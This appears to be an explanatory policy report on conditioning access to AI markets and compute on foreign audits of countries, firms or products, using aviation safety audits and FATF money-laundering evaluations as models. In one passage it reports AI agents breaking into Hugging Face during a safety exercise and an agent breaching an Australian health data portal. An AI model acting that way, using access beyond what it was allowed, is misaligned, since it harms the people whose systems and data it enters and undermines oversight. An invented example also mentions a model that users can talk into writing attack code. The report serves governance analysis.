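# Making access to AI markets and computing power depend on foreign audit results

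## What does it mean to make access depend on a foreign audit?

An access condition lets a company enter a market, or obtain a supply it needs, only if an audit has gone well. In aviation, for example, the US can bar a country's airlines when American officials judge that country's safety oversight to be below the international standard. In artificial intelligence (AI), the condition would apply to permission to sell AI models or to the supply of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute can be supplied as chips or as time on chips in somebody else's data centre. The audit is foreign when the audited party and the government that decides on access are in different countries.

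An audit is an outsider's examination of whether a government, company or product meets a stated standard. People in AI use the word loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much compute a training run used, and evaluation measures the characteristics of a model or organisation. An audit may draw on both, but it ends in a judgment about whether information is accurate or a standard has been met. If a laboratory tests a model and reports only a score, no government can sensibly refuse the model entry on that basis until someone has decided which scores are unacceptable.

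### Countries, firms and products

In a country audit, the auditors examine a government's laws, its regulator, and whether the regulator enforces those laws. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international body certify countries' AI oversight this way. They model the proposal partly on the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, whose evaluators check whether a country has rules and whether its authorities carry them out.

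An AI audit would draw on facts like those Lee and Hedlin set out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal body for testing models has about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have much wider powers, but several ministries and agencies share the work, and China has no specialised central institute. An auditor could fail either country, or neither, depending on how the standard weighs legal powers against staff and money.

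The closest published work is a scorecard, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers by criteria such as cross-border enforcement and rules for AI agents (systems that act on their own). Its data on certification and enforcement came from public searches, which can show that a rule exists but reveal little about whether anyone applies it.

A firm audit covers one company or site, such as an AI developer or a data centre, while a product test covers one item, such as an aircraft type, a chip or a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that even a thorough model test is no substitute for auditing the firm. A developer can cause harm with a model it never releases, or have one stolen, and testing the public product would not reveal either problem.

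Who conducts the audit can vary too. In aviation, an international body, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits governments. The state that grants access may prefer to do the examination itself. China does this for AI services. Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass security assessments before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The developer's home state has the easiest legal access, but it also has an industry to protect. Private auditors can also do the work on a government's orders. Illinois has introduced annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A foreign government that obtained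 one of those reports would still have to decide whether to trust it.

### What a government does with the result

Recognition means that a government accepts another country's audit, certificate or supervision in place of its own, which makes entry easier. Without it, a producer that sells in two countries must have the same product assessed twice, as the Swiss economic affairs office SECO explains in *International Agreements*.

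Governments can recognise foreign assessments to different degrees. The US standards institute NIST describes agreements on telecoms equipment under which governments may accept test reports from each other's laboratories, or also accept each other's certificates. In both cases the importing country's technical requirements still apply. The agreement between the US and the EU, reproduced in the Trade Compliance Center's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, also leaves each side's standards unchanged. The foreign laboratory therefore tests against the importer's rules, and accepting the other country's rules as good enough is a further concession. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that the worldwide networks through which accreditation bodies recognise one another's certificates do not yet cover AI.

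Under an access condition, a state refuses entry by default and allows it after a good audit finding. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, accepts that certificates in other sectors matter because of the market and policy conditions around them. An access condition is about the bluntest such condition a state can create.

A penalty punishes a company that already sells in a market, or a country that already buys chips, for failing or refusing an audit. The penalty may be a loss of access, a loss of money or a place on a public blacklist. Under a penalty, a developer that nobody has audited can carry on until an auditor arrives, whereas an access condition would keep it out.

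Punishing a developer for refusing a foreign audit is awkward, because its own government may be behind the refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, often before release. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), which relies on one newspaper's account, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, then dropped the request. If that account is right, a British penalty for missing the test would have punished companies for doing what their own government asked.

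### Where a government can cut access

A state could most obviously apply the condition to the sale of a model, or of an online service that runs on it. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies outside the EU if they place systems or models on the EU market or if people in the EU use the outputs, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. Trager and colleagues go further, proposing that states refuse any goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which could cover cars as well as chatbots.

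A government could also attach the condition to the publication of a model's weights, but this is difficult. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can run the model with far less compute than it took to train. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, so the condition has to be enforced before release. The developer's own government is best placed to do that. A foreign government can forbid its companies to host or sell the model, but it cannot recall the copies.

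A chip can be in only one place at a time, so Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest of AI's inputs to control across borders. US export controls already apply to chips. Remote access means using chips in a distant data centre over a network, without owning or importing them, so the data-centre operator becomes the gatekeeper. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, operators above a certain size (their example is 1,000 data-centre-grade chips) would have to refuse unlicensed developers. Remote access is also easier to withdraw, since an operator can close an account within hours, while a supplier has little control over a chip it has already delivered.

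### The steps of a scheme

Such schemes need roughly the same sequence of steps whether they cover airline safety or AI: a standard, an audit, a finding, a decision on access, an appeal and a way to regain access.

The standard has to be specific enough for an auditor to apply. In October 2026, the EU cited its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers how providers of high-risk systems manage quality. Following it is voluntary, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), but a provider that does is legally presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirement.

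*Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, divides an audit into selection (choosing what to look at), determination (establishing the facts), review, decision and attestation. Surveillance follows, to check that the result still holds.

How long an audit result stays valid matters more in AI than in most fields, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

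Someone must decide how an audit's finding affects access, and a body other than the auditor often does so. For example, ICAO publishes its audits, but national authorities choose whether to keep an airline out. Two governments can therefore read the same report and act differently.

A company might appeal because the auditor got the facts wrong or because the consequence is too harsh. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before the audit's conclusions become final. An appeal against the consequence is a complaint against the government, so it needs a court or at least a second official, and a foreign developer may find it much harder to pursue. The Bureau of Indian Standards' draft standard on AI assessment schemes has one chapter on appeals and another on patches and updates.

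Finally, a party that fails an audit needs a way to regain access. Otherwise, failure amounts to a permanent ban, and the party has little reason to fix anything. ISO's revised vocabulary for this field added the terms "expiry" and "restoration" (ISO, 2020). In aviation, restoring access can include practical help. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US trained people on site, and the country resolved the safety concern.

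### An invented example

Suppose that Tessel, an imaginary developer in country B, has a new model to sell in country A. It also wants to rent chips in country C to train its next model. B has a decent AI law, but its regulator has only eleven employees and has never inspected anyone. Tessel still guards its weights well, and its safety staff have the authority to stop a release. But Tessel has not noticed that a patient user can talk the new model into writing working attack code.

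If A and C base access on a country audit, Tessel can neither sell in A nor use computing power in C, despite its good habits. The auditors find that B does not enforce its law, so A closes its market to models from B, and C's data centres turn away customers from B.

If access depends on an audit of the firm, auditors spend a month at Tessel and report that its security and decision-making meet the standard. Tessel gets both the market and the chips. A sloppier rival fails the audit and gets neither. The attack-code flaw may well go undetected, because the auditors spent the month examining how Tessel runs itself, not trying to break one model.

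With a product test, the two answers differ. A's testers find the attack code, so A refuses the new model but still admits an older Tessel model that lacks the flaw. C learns almost nothing, because Tessel wants C's chips to train a model that does not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

The country audit can be unfair, but it is the only one of the three that provides evidence about developers nobody has heard of yet, and it spares A from sending auditors to every firm in B. It is weak evidence about any single firm, though, whether B passes or fails. If B is strict but Tessel is careless, Tessel still gets in. The remedies also differ. Tessel can fix a flawed model and have it retested, whereas after a failed country audit it can lobby its government or move.

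Governments can combine the three. For example, Trager and colleagues expect certification of a country to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports to it. A could also recognise tests from B's regulator instead of testing products itself, but that regulator has only eleven employees, so A would have to take much of its work on trust.

### Why some states want such conditions and others object

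AI systems in one country can do damage in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases from 2026. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia does not control how the US supervises OpenAI. Setting conditions on access to its market would give Australia some leverage, though probably not much on its own.

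Another argument concerns competition between governments. Trager and colleagues reason that if one country thinks lax rules will give its firms an edge, others come under pressure to loosen theirs, and developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. If markets refused products from lax countries, that would remove much of the advantage. This argument rests on incentives, and it supports auditing countries more than testing products, because a test of the finished model does not reveal what risks the developer ran while building it.

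The first objection is about sovereignty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), itself a proposal for an international AI organisation, predicts that states will be reluctant to hand over decisions in so sensitive an area. A related worry is that a rival government could use inspections to learn how the leading developers build their models. Because of this risk, Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of firms mainly to their home governments. They also concede that a leading state which insisted on monitoring firms abroad would be applying its laws outside its territory, which would be controversial. Countries without much AI industry fear that others will write standards that shut them out.

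Firms also face the cost of meeting several countries' demands at once, which Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, think falls hardest on small firms. They cite an estimate from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that compatible frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. The range is wide, and the estimate supports recognition as much as it counts against access conditions. However, Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, suggests that countries hoping to build an AI industry may prefer to carry out assessments at home rather than recognize foreign ones, even at higher cost, because doing the work would give them evaluators of their own.

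## How do aviation authorities act on audits of other countries?

Governments have made foreign airlines' access depend on audits of their home countries for more than thirty years. The legal basis is the Chicago Convention, which governments signed in December 1944. Article 33 of the treaty text, ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), obliges each member state to recognise another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the other state's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. A Kenyan crew can therefore land a Kenyan aircraft in Paris without French officials certifying either of them first.

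If Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, France could stop recognising its certificates. France could also refuse to let Kenyan airlines run scheduled flights there, since Article 6 requires a foreign airline to get the state's permission first. But the Convention didn't provide for routine checks that countries met the minimum, and for decades governments mostly trusted each other to do so. The US began assessing foreign regulators in 1992. ICAO's programme of regular audits followed in 1999, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024).

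### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO audits the authority that supervises aviation, not the airlines. As ICAO describes the process, a state signs a memorandum of understanding and submits information about its aviation sector through an online system. ICAO uses this information to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. It chooses states partly by risk, based on earlier audit results, the amount of air traffic, and whether the state has fixed its past problems.

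The auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 items in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. The table lists these elements, with the average percentage scores of the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
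|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with the international standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with defined duties, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 |
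| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of those that already hold a licence | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving problems | Timely correction of safety issues, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A country that builds no aircraft, for instance, can skip the questions on aircraft design. The state has to supply the evidence, and if ICAO cannot get enough of it, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question as not satisfactory. The score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is then:

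score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70%. Every question has equal weight, so a missing procedure for amending regulations lowers the score as much as a missing programme for inspecting airlines. ICAO partly compensates by calculating a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety.

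Governments seem to have improved more at setting up regulators than at using them. Over the ten years, scores for the first five elements, which ICAO classes as "establishment", rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the last three, classed as "implementation", rose by only 3.7. About 45% of states still lack a complete programme for checking that licensed airlines follow the rules, and about 40% have no procedures for graduated penalties such as fines and suspensions.

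When a state says it has fixed a problem, ICAO verifies the fix before closing the finding. It can verify a new law or procedure from documents, but it sends a team if it needs to see the regulator at work. Between audits, ICAO can send a mandatory information request. If the state does not answer fully and on time, ICAO can issue a finding for that alone, so a state cannot protect its score by not responding.

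The worst audit result is a "significant safety concern". ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or other approval holder keep using its approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The concern is about the state's supervision, and ICAO warns that it does not necessarily indicate a defect in any particular airline or aircraft.

Anyone can look up a country's scores by technical area in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. When there is a significant safety concern, ICAO also gives the detailed findings to all its member states so that they can take whatever action they think necessary. ICAO itself can do very little. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains that it cannot close airspace, shut down routes or condemn an airline for poor safety.

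ICAO also depends on states to let its auditors in. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members. Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen were among the six it had never audited, and for Afghanistan and Iraq it had only examined documents. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten audits or other visits at the request of states, despite its attempts to discourage such requests.

### Governments choose the consequence

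Governments responded differently to the same safety problem in Thailand. The country met only 21 of 100 criteria in an ICAO inspection in January 2015, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, and ICAO issued a significant safety concern that June. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the US gave Thailand its lower safety rating, while the EU reviewed the case and left Thai airlines off its blacklist. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the US did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

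The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of other countries. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* covers any country whose airlines fly to the US, want to, or sell seats jointly with a US airline. US inspectors apply ICAO's standards, including the eight critical elements, and the FAA decides whether the country meets them. Like ICAO, the FAA assesses the country's regulator rather than its individual airlines.

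The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and Category 2 if it does not, according to the agency's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, which covers Costa Rica's downgrade to Category 2, says the reasons for that rating can include a lack of technical expertise, trained staff, record keeping or inspection procedures. The FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results with the country's regulator in February 2019, before announcing the rating.

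According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, airlines from a country with a Category 2 rating may keep their US flights and code-shares at the level that existed when the FAA made its assessment, but they cannot add routes or flights. (In a code-share, one airline sells seats under its own name on another's flight.) US officials also inspect the existing flights more closely. An airline can still offer a new service by leasing the aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline in another country, an arrangement known as a wet lease.

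The freeze is much harder on newcomers than on established airlines. An airline with thirty daily flights to the US keeps all thirty, but one that was about to open its first route can't open it. The AI equivalent would let a developer keep selling its current models but bar it from launching new ones. That would hurt a company whose models go out of date within months much more than the freeze hurts an airline.

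### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. On 25 May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Aeroméxico, Volaris and Viva Aerobus, the main Mexican airlines, could keep flying to the US but could not open new routes there. The FAA also made US airlines take their codes off flights that Mexican airlines operated, which was stricter than the general rule suggests. Delta could therefore no longer sell seats under its own name on flights of its partner Aeroméxico.

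Mexico changed its aviation law and addressed the deficiencies with technical help from the FAA, which restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023. The freeze had lasted almost 28 months, while travel was recovering from the pandemic and US airlines remained free to add Mexican routes. Mexico's total loss is hard to estimate because most of it consists of flights that airlines never scheduled.

The Mexican airlines could not end the freeze by improving their own operations, since the FAA had faulted their regulator. They could only press their government to act. The freeze also hurt Delta, an American company with no say over Mexican inspectors. Country audits are more or less supposed to work this way, but 28 months is a long time for companies to bear the consequences of a regulator's failings. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still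 listed Mexico in Category 1, and it listed Bangladesh in Category 2.

### The European blacklist

The EU can ban an airline from its airspace entirely. Regulation 2111/2005 created a common blacklist after an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh in 2004, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline, Flash Airlines, but the passengers had no way of knowing.

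Under the regulation's annex, the European Commission must consider verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at an airline, which may come from inspections of its aircraft at European airports, accident investigations or bans elsewhere. It must also consider whether the airline is able and willing to fix the problems, and whether the airline's government is able and willing to supervise it. A ban can therefore be based on an audit of the firm, an audit of the country or both.

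Article 7 entitles an airline to a hearing before the Commission decides, although the Commission may take urgency into account. Under the implementing rules, the airline normally has ten working days to comment in writing and can ask to present its case in person to the EU's Air Safety Committee, which consists of experts from the member states. The committee met for three days in May 2026 and agreed unanimously on the latest changes, according to Al Bayan's *تحديث أوروبي جديد لقائمة السلامة الجوية يشمل 154 شركة محظورة* (2026).

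After that update, the EU's ban covered 154 airlines. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considers inadequate, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Another 22 were Russian. The EU had begun listing Russian airlines in 2022, when Russia let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. The remaining six were individual airlines from other countries, including Air Zimbabwe and Iraqi Airways. Two more airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, could fly to the EU only with certain aircraft types.

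A country-wide ban covers every airline that the country certifies, whatever its size or reputation. The EU added Tanzania to its list of banned airlines in June 2025, and the list names 34 Tanzanian airlines, including the national carrier, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The European Commission can make exceptions. It bans Angola's airlines but exempts TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. Such exceptions seem a sensible remedy for the main unfairness of a country audit, which is that good airlines are banned along with bad ones, provided that the EU is prepared to do the extra work of examining individual companies.

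Each airline from a country that is not on the list must pass a separate check to get an EU permit called a third-country operator authorisation. Air Express Algeria was refused this permit on safety grounds, and the Commission then put the airline on the blacklist in June 2026. Air Algérie, from the same country, was unaffected.

Getting off the list can take many years. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and took them off the list only in June 2026. Kyrgyzstan had resolved ICAO's safety concern years earlier, with the foreign help that Trager and colleagues describe, but the EU kept its ban until it was itself satisfied. The Commission says that governments under scrutiny often improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list.

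African airlines have long objected that the list singles out their continent, and 12 of the 16 countries are African. ICAO's scores partly support the Commission. In 2024, the average score for resolving safety problems was 35.7% in ICAO's Western and Central African region and 70.5% in its European and North Atlantic region. But a regional average does not show whether Precision Air, one of the banned Tanzanian airlines, is safe.

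An airline on the list can also lose passengers on routes outside Europe. In a Eurobarometer survey, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, according to WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The survey measured stated intentions, and only 12% said they check the list before flying, so the real effect on bookings is probably smaller. In the same survey, 75% trusted the EU to update the list on safety grounds without political or economic influence.

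### Has any of this made flying safer?

ICAO offers two pieces of evidence that its audits work, and neither is strong. For the first, ICAO projected fatal accidents by applying the lowest rate recorded between 1975 and 1999 to later traffic, and found that far fewer happened. The comparison has no control group and assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without audits, although aircraft, navigation and training were all getting better. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed but does not estimate how much of the gap is due to the audits.

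The second piece of evidence is that states tend to score higher when ICAO audits them again. ICAO found that, in repeat audits over ten years, 50 scores rose by an average of 20.8 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.3, for an overall average gain of 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign of the programme's positive effect. However, 44% of the scores fell, and a higher score means that the regulator satisfied more of the audit questions, which doesn't show that fewer people died.

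A better test would compare countries' accident rates before and after a US downgrade or EU ban with rates in similar countries that had neither. Even this would be difficult, because fatal accidents are so rare that a small country with a poor regulator may go a decade without one, and because a banned airline may fly less, which by itself reduces the number of accidents.

The case for access conditions in aviation therefore rests more on what regulators do than on accident statistics. Mexico changed its law and Kyrgyzstan rebuilt its oversight while airlines were losing business. I expect the lost business encouraged these reforms, but ICAO and the FAA were also giving technical assistance at the time, and two cases are too few to distinguish the effects of the two.

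### Approving an aircraft type

Access also depends on product tests. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies that the design is safe by issuing a type certificate. Other countries usually validate that certificate instead of repeating all the work, but they can refuse or ask for more data, as The Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft* explains. Article 33 lets an American-registered jet fly into Toronto, but Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, must still accept the design before a Canadian buyer can put the same jet on Canada's register.

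Bilateral agreements determine how much a regulator checks when it validates another's approval. Under the US-EU agreement, in force since 2011, each side accepts some of the other's approvals without a technical review and focuses on selected safety issues in the rest. A regulator that rechecks less relies more on the other being competent and independent of the manufacturers it oversees.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed that relying on another country's certification can be deadly. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and foreign regulators largely accepted the result. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both accidents, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

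China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The EU followed on 12 March and also barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX in its airspace. Canada acted on 13 March, and the US, which had certified the aircraft, did so later that day. Regulators could move this fast because they had the right to close their own airspace without the FAA's agreement or a completed audit.

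The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return to service. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself rather than delegating this to the FAA, and on a wider review of the flight controls than the changes required. It also wanted a full understanding of both accidents and adequate training for pilots. EASA's test pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX that November, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some requirements of its own, such as a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them.

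Canada became warier too. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canadian officials had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX and have examined American designs far more closely since. He says staff retirements and transfers have also slowed the work. The FAA looked more closely at how it lets manufacturers certify their own aircraft.

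Validation can take years when the certifying regulator is less familiar. China's aviation authority certified the C919, a single-aisle airliner from the state-owned manufacturer COMAC, in September 2022, and it began commercial service the following May. Although the EU and China have had an aviation safety agreement since 2020, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said in 2025 that European approval would take another three to six years. EASA has decades of experience with American certification and much less with China's, so a Chinese certificate probably saves it less work than an American one.

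### The American threat against Canadian aircraft

In January 2026, a dispute between the US and Canada tested whether aircraft certification could remain a technical matter. The FAA had certified four Gulfstream business jets, the G500, G600, G700 and G800, between 2018 and 2025, but Canada had not. According to Gradek, Transport Canada worried that fuel could freeze in very cold conditions. The FAA had exempted Gulfstream from its fuel-icing rule so that the company could get the jets certified first and deal with the problem later, and Canada hesitated to do the same.

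On 29 January, President Donald Trump announced that the US was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams, and threatened a 50% tariff. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) noted that it was unclear how he could do this. The US had 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft on its register, many of them flown by American regional airlines. A White House official then said that any action would affect only new aircraft, according to Travel Extra's *Donald Trump threatens to ‘decertify’ Canadian-made aircraft*.

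The Telegraph India reported that, under existing regulations, the FAA appears able to revoke a certificate only for safety reasons. Richard Aboulafia, an industry consultant, said in Meta.mk's *Трамп им ги одзема сертификатите на сите авиони произведени во Канада* that no president had ever decertified aircraft directly and that using aircraft safety as a trade-war tool was a terrible idea. Airline officials warned that other countries could copy the tactic.

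Canada certified all four Gulfstream models in February. Gradek thinks Trump's announcement changed Transport Canada's position. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that political pressure had influenced the decision. The timing supports Gradek's view, but the review had been under way for years and may have been nearly finished. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without Transport Canada's technical file.

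Trump returned to the subject in September, after trade talks had collapsed, and threatened to ban sales of aircraft from Bombardier, the Canadian business-jet maker. According to The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026), he dropped the threat on 19 October, citing the company's American employees, including 1,500 in Wichita, Kansas, rather than safety.

The American certificates stayed in force, perhaps partly because the FAA's powers are limited. But Canada might have given way on a genuine safety concern, and if it did, the threat worked without the US withdrawing any certificates. A government that wanted to keep out a rival's AI models could make similar threats. It would probably meet less resistance, because AI has no body of technical rules that outsiders could use to check the government's reasons.

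### What aviation has that AI lacks

Canada and the US disagreed about a written rule on fuel icing and a recorded exemption from it, so Gradek could explain the dispute to a journalist in a few sentences. ICAO's questions also come from written sources, namely the Convention, its annexes and published guidance, and Article 38 requires states to notify ICAO when their national rules differ from the international standards. Many states do this badly, but they know which rules to compare. In AI, an auditor could not use the EU's new quality management standard to decide how dangerous a model must be before a government should keep it out.

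Aviation also has accident data. ICAO can count fatal accidents back to 1975. The count shows whether flying has become less deadly, though it does not prove that audits work. The Convention requires states to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory and to let the country of registration send observers. Accident investigation is the weakest of ICAO's audit areas, with an average score of 56.1%, but aviation's combined record of accident counts and investigations is still far better than anything in AI. Without a specific federal duty on American developers to report incidents, it would be hard to check whether countries that passed an AI audit went on to have fewer incidents than those that failed.

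Finally, ICAO can expect practically every member state to have a civil aviation authority, even if it is understaffed. After a quarter of a century of audits, about 45% of states still do not ensure that their aviation and accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people. But many governments have no specialised AI regulator, so an AI certification body modelled on ICAO would have to fail them at the outset or spend its first years helping them set one up.

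Small countries could share a regulator. ICAO allows a state to delegate safety work to a regional organisation or another state, but the delegating state remains responsible for the result. Six Eastern Caribbean countries, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, have a joint aviation authority, so each doesn't have to pay for a full set of inspectors. All six were in Category 2 on the FAA's April 2025 list.

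## How does a poor money-laundering evaluation restrict a country's access to finance?

A country that does badly in an evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can lose foreign investment, loans and banking services, although FATF has no power to withhold them. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak defences against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and others decide how to treat those countries. Private banks make many of these decisions, whereas in aviation governments make them.

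The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created FATF in 1989. Unlike ICAO, FATF is not based on a treaty, so its standards have no legal force in a country until that country writes them into its own law. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 countries and territories in its network, most of which take part through regional bodies.

### How governments evaluate each other

In a FATF mutual evaluation, officials from other governments compare a country's laws and institutions with FATF's 40 Recommendations. For example, one Recommendation requires banks to identify their customers, and another requires them to report suspicious transactions. The evaluators rate the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

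FATF's evaluators also rate the country on 11 Immediate Outcomes, which concern results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The possible ratings are high, substantial, moderate and low, according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's guide to the outcomes. Even a moderate rating means that the country needs major improvements. A government has more room to dispute these 11 broad judgments about practice than an ICAO result, which is based on counting answers to hundreds of questions.

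FATF's (2024) procedures for the current round allow plenty of time for disputes over an evaluation. Preparation starts at least 18 months before the plenary, where all members meet to consider the report. After visiting the country, the evaluators exchange drafts with its government and meet officials in person to settle disagreements. The plenary then spends three or four hours on the report, focusing on a few disputed points.

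The plenary can change the evaluators' text only by consensus, so a government that dislikes a rating has to persuade nearly everyone there to change it. Powerful members go through the same process. In October 2026 the plenary adopted reports on Mexico and the US and planned to publish them in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

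### From a poor report to the lists

Under the October 2024 version of the procedures, FATF refers a country to a special review group if its report meets any one of these criteria:

- The country is partially compliant or non-compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has one of those ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions.
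- It has low or moderate ratings on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low ones.
- It has low ratings on at least six outcomes.

The first threshold used to be 20 Recommendations, so FATF has become stricter about laws. A government with direct knowledge of a serious problem can also nominate another country for review. FATF also reviews countries that stay out of its network or don't publish their evaluations on time.

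FATF doesn't pursue every country that meets the criteria. It gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits). The previous threshold was $5 billion in financial assets. When it announced the change, FATF (2024) said that it would not actively review countries that the UN classes as least developed unless members agreed that a particular country posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion threshold avoids active review only if members agree that it does *not* pose such a risk. If members disagree, the country would therefore avoid review under the announcement but not under the procedures. FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026 and may have resolved this discrepancy.

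A country that FATF refers for review normally gets a one-year observation period to fix the main problems, though least developed countries can get two years. If the country fixes enough in that time, FATF doesn't list it. If it doesn't, FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks senior politicians to commit to it. Once the country agrees, FATF places it under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

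If the country breaks the promise or refuses to make one, FATF can move it to the black list, formally a "call for action". FATF first asks other countries to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions. If that fails, it can ask for countermeasures. These include refusing to let the country's banks open branches abroad and forbidding new banking relationships with them, according to Head Topics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026).

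FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), FATF removed four of them on 30 October and added none, leaving 18.

| List | Countries and territories | What FATF asks others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list (18) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consider the risk, without automatic extra checks |
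| Black list | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence |
| Black list | Iran, North Korea | Apply countermeasures |

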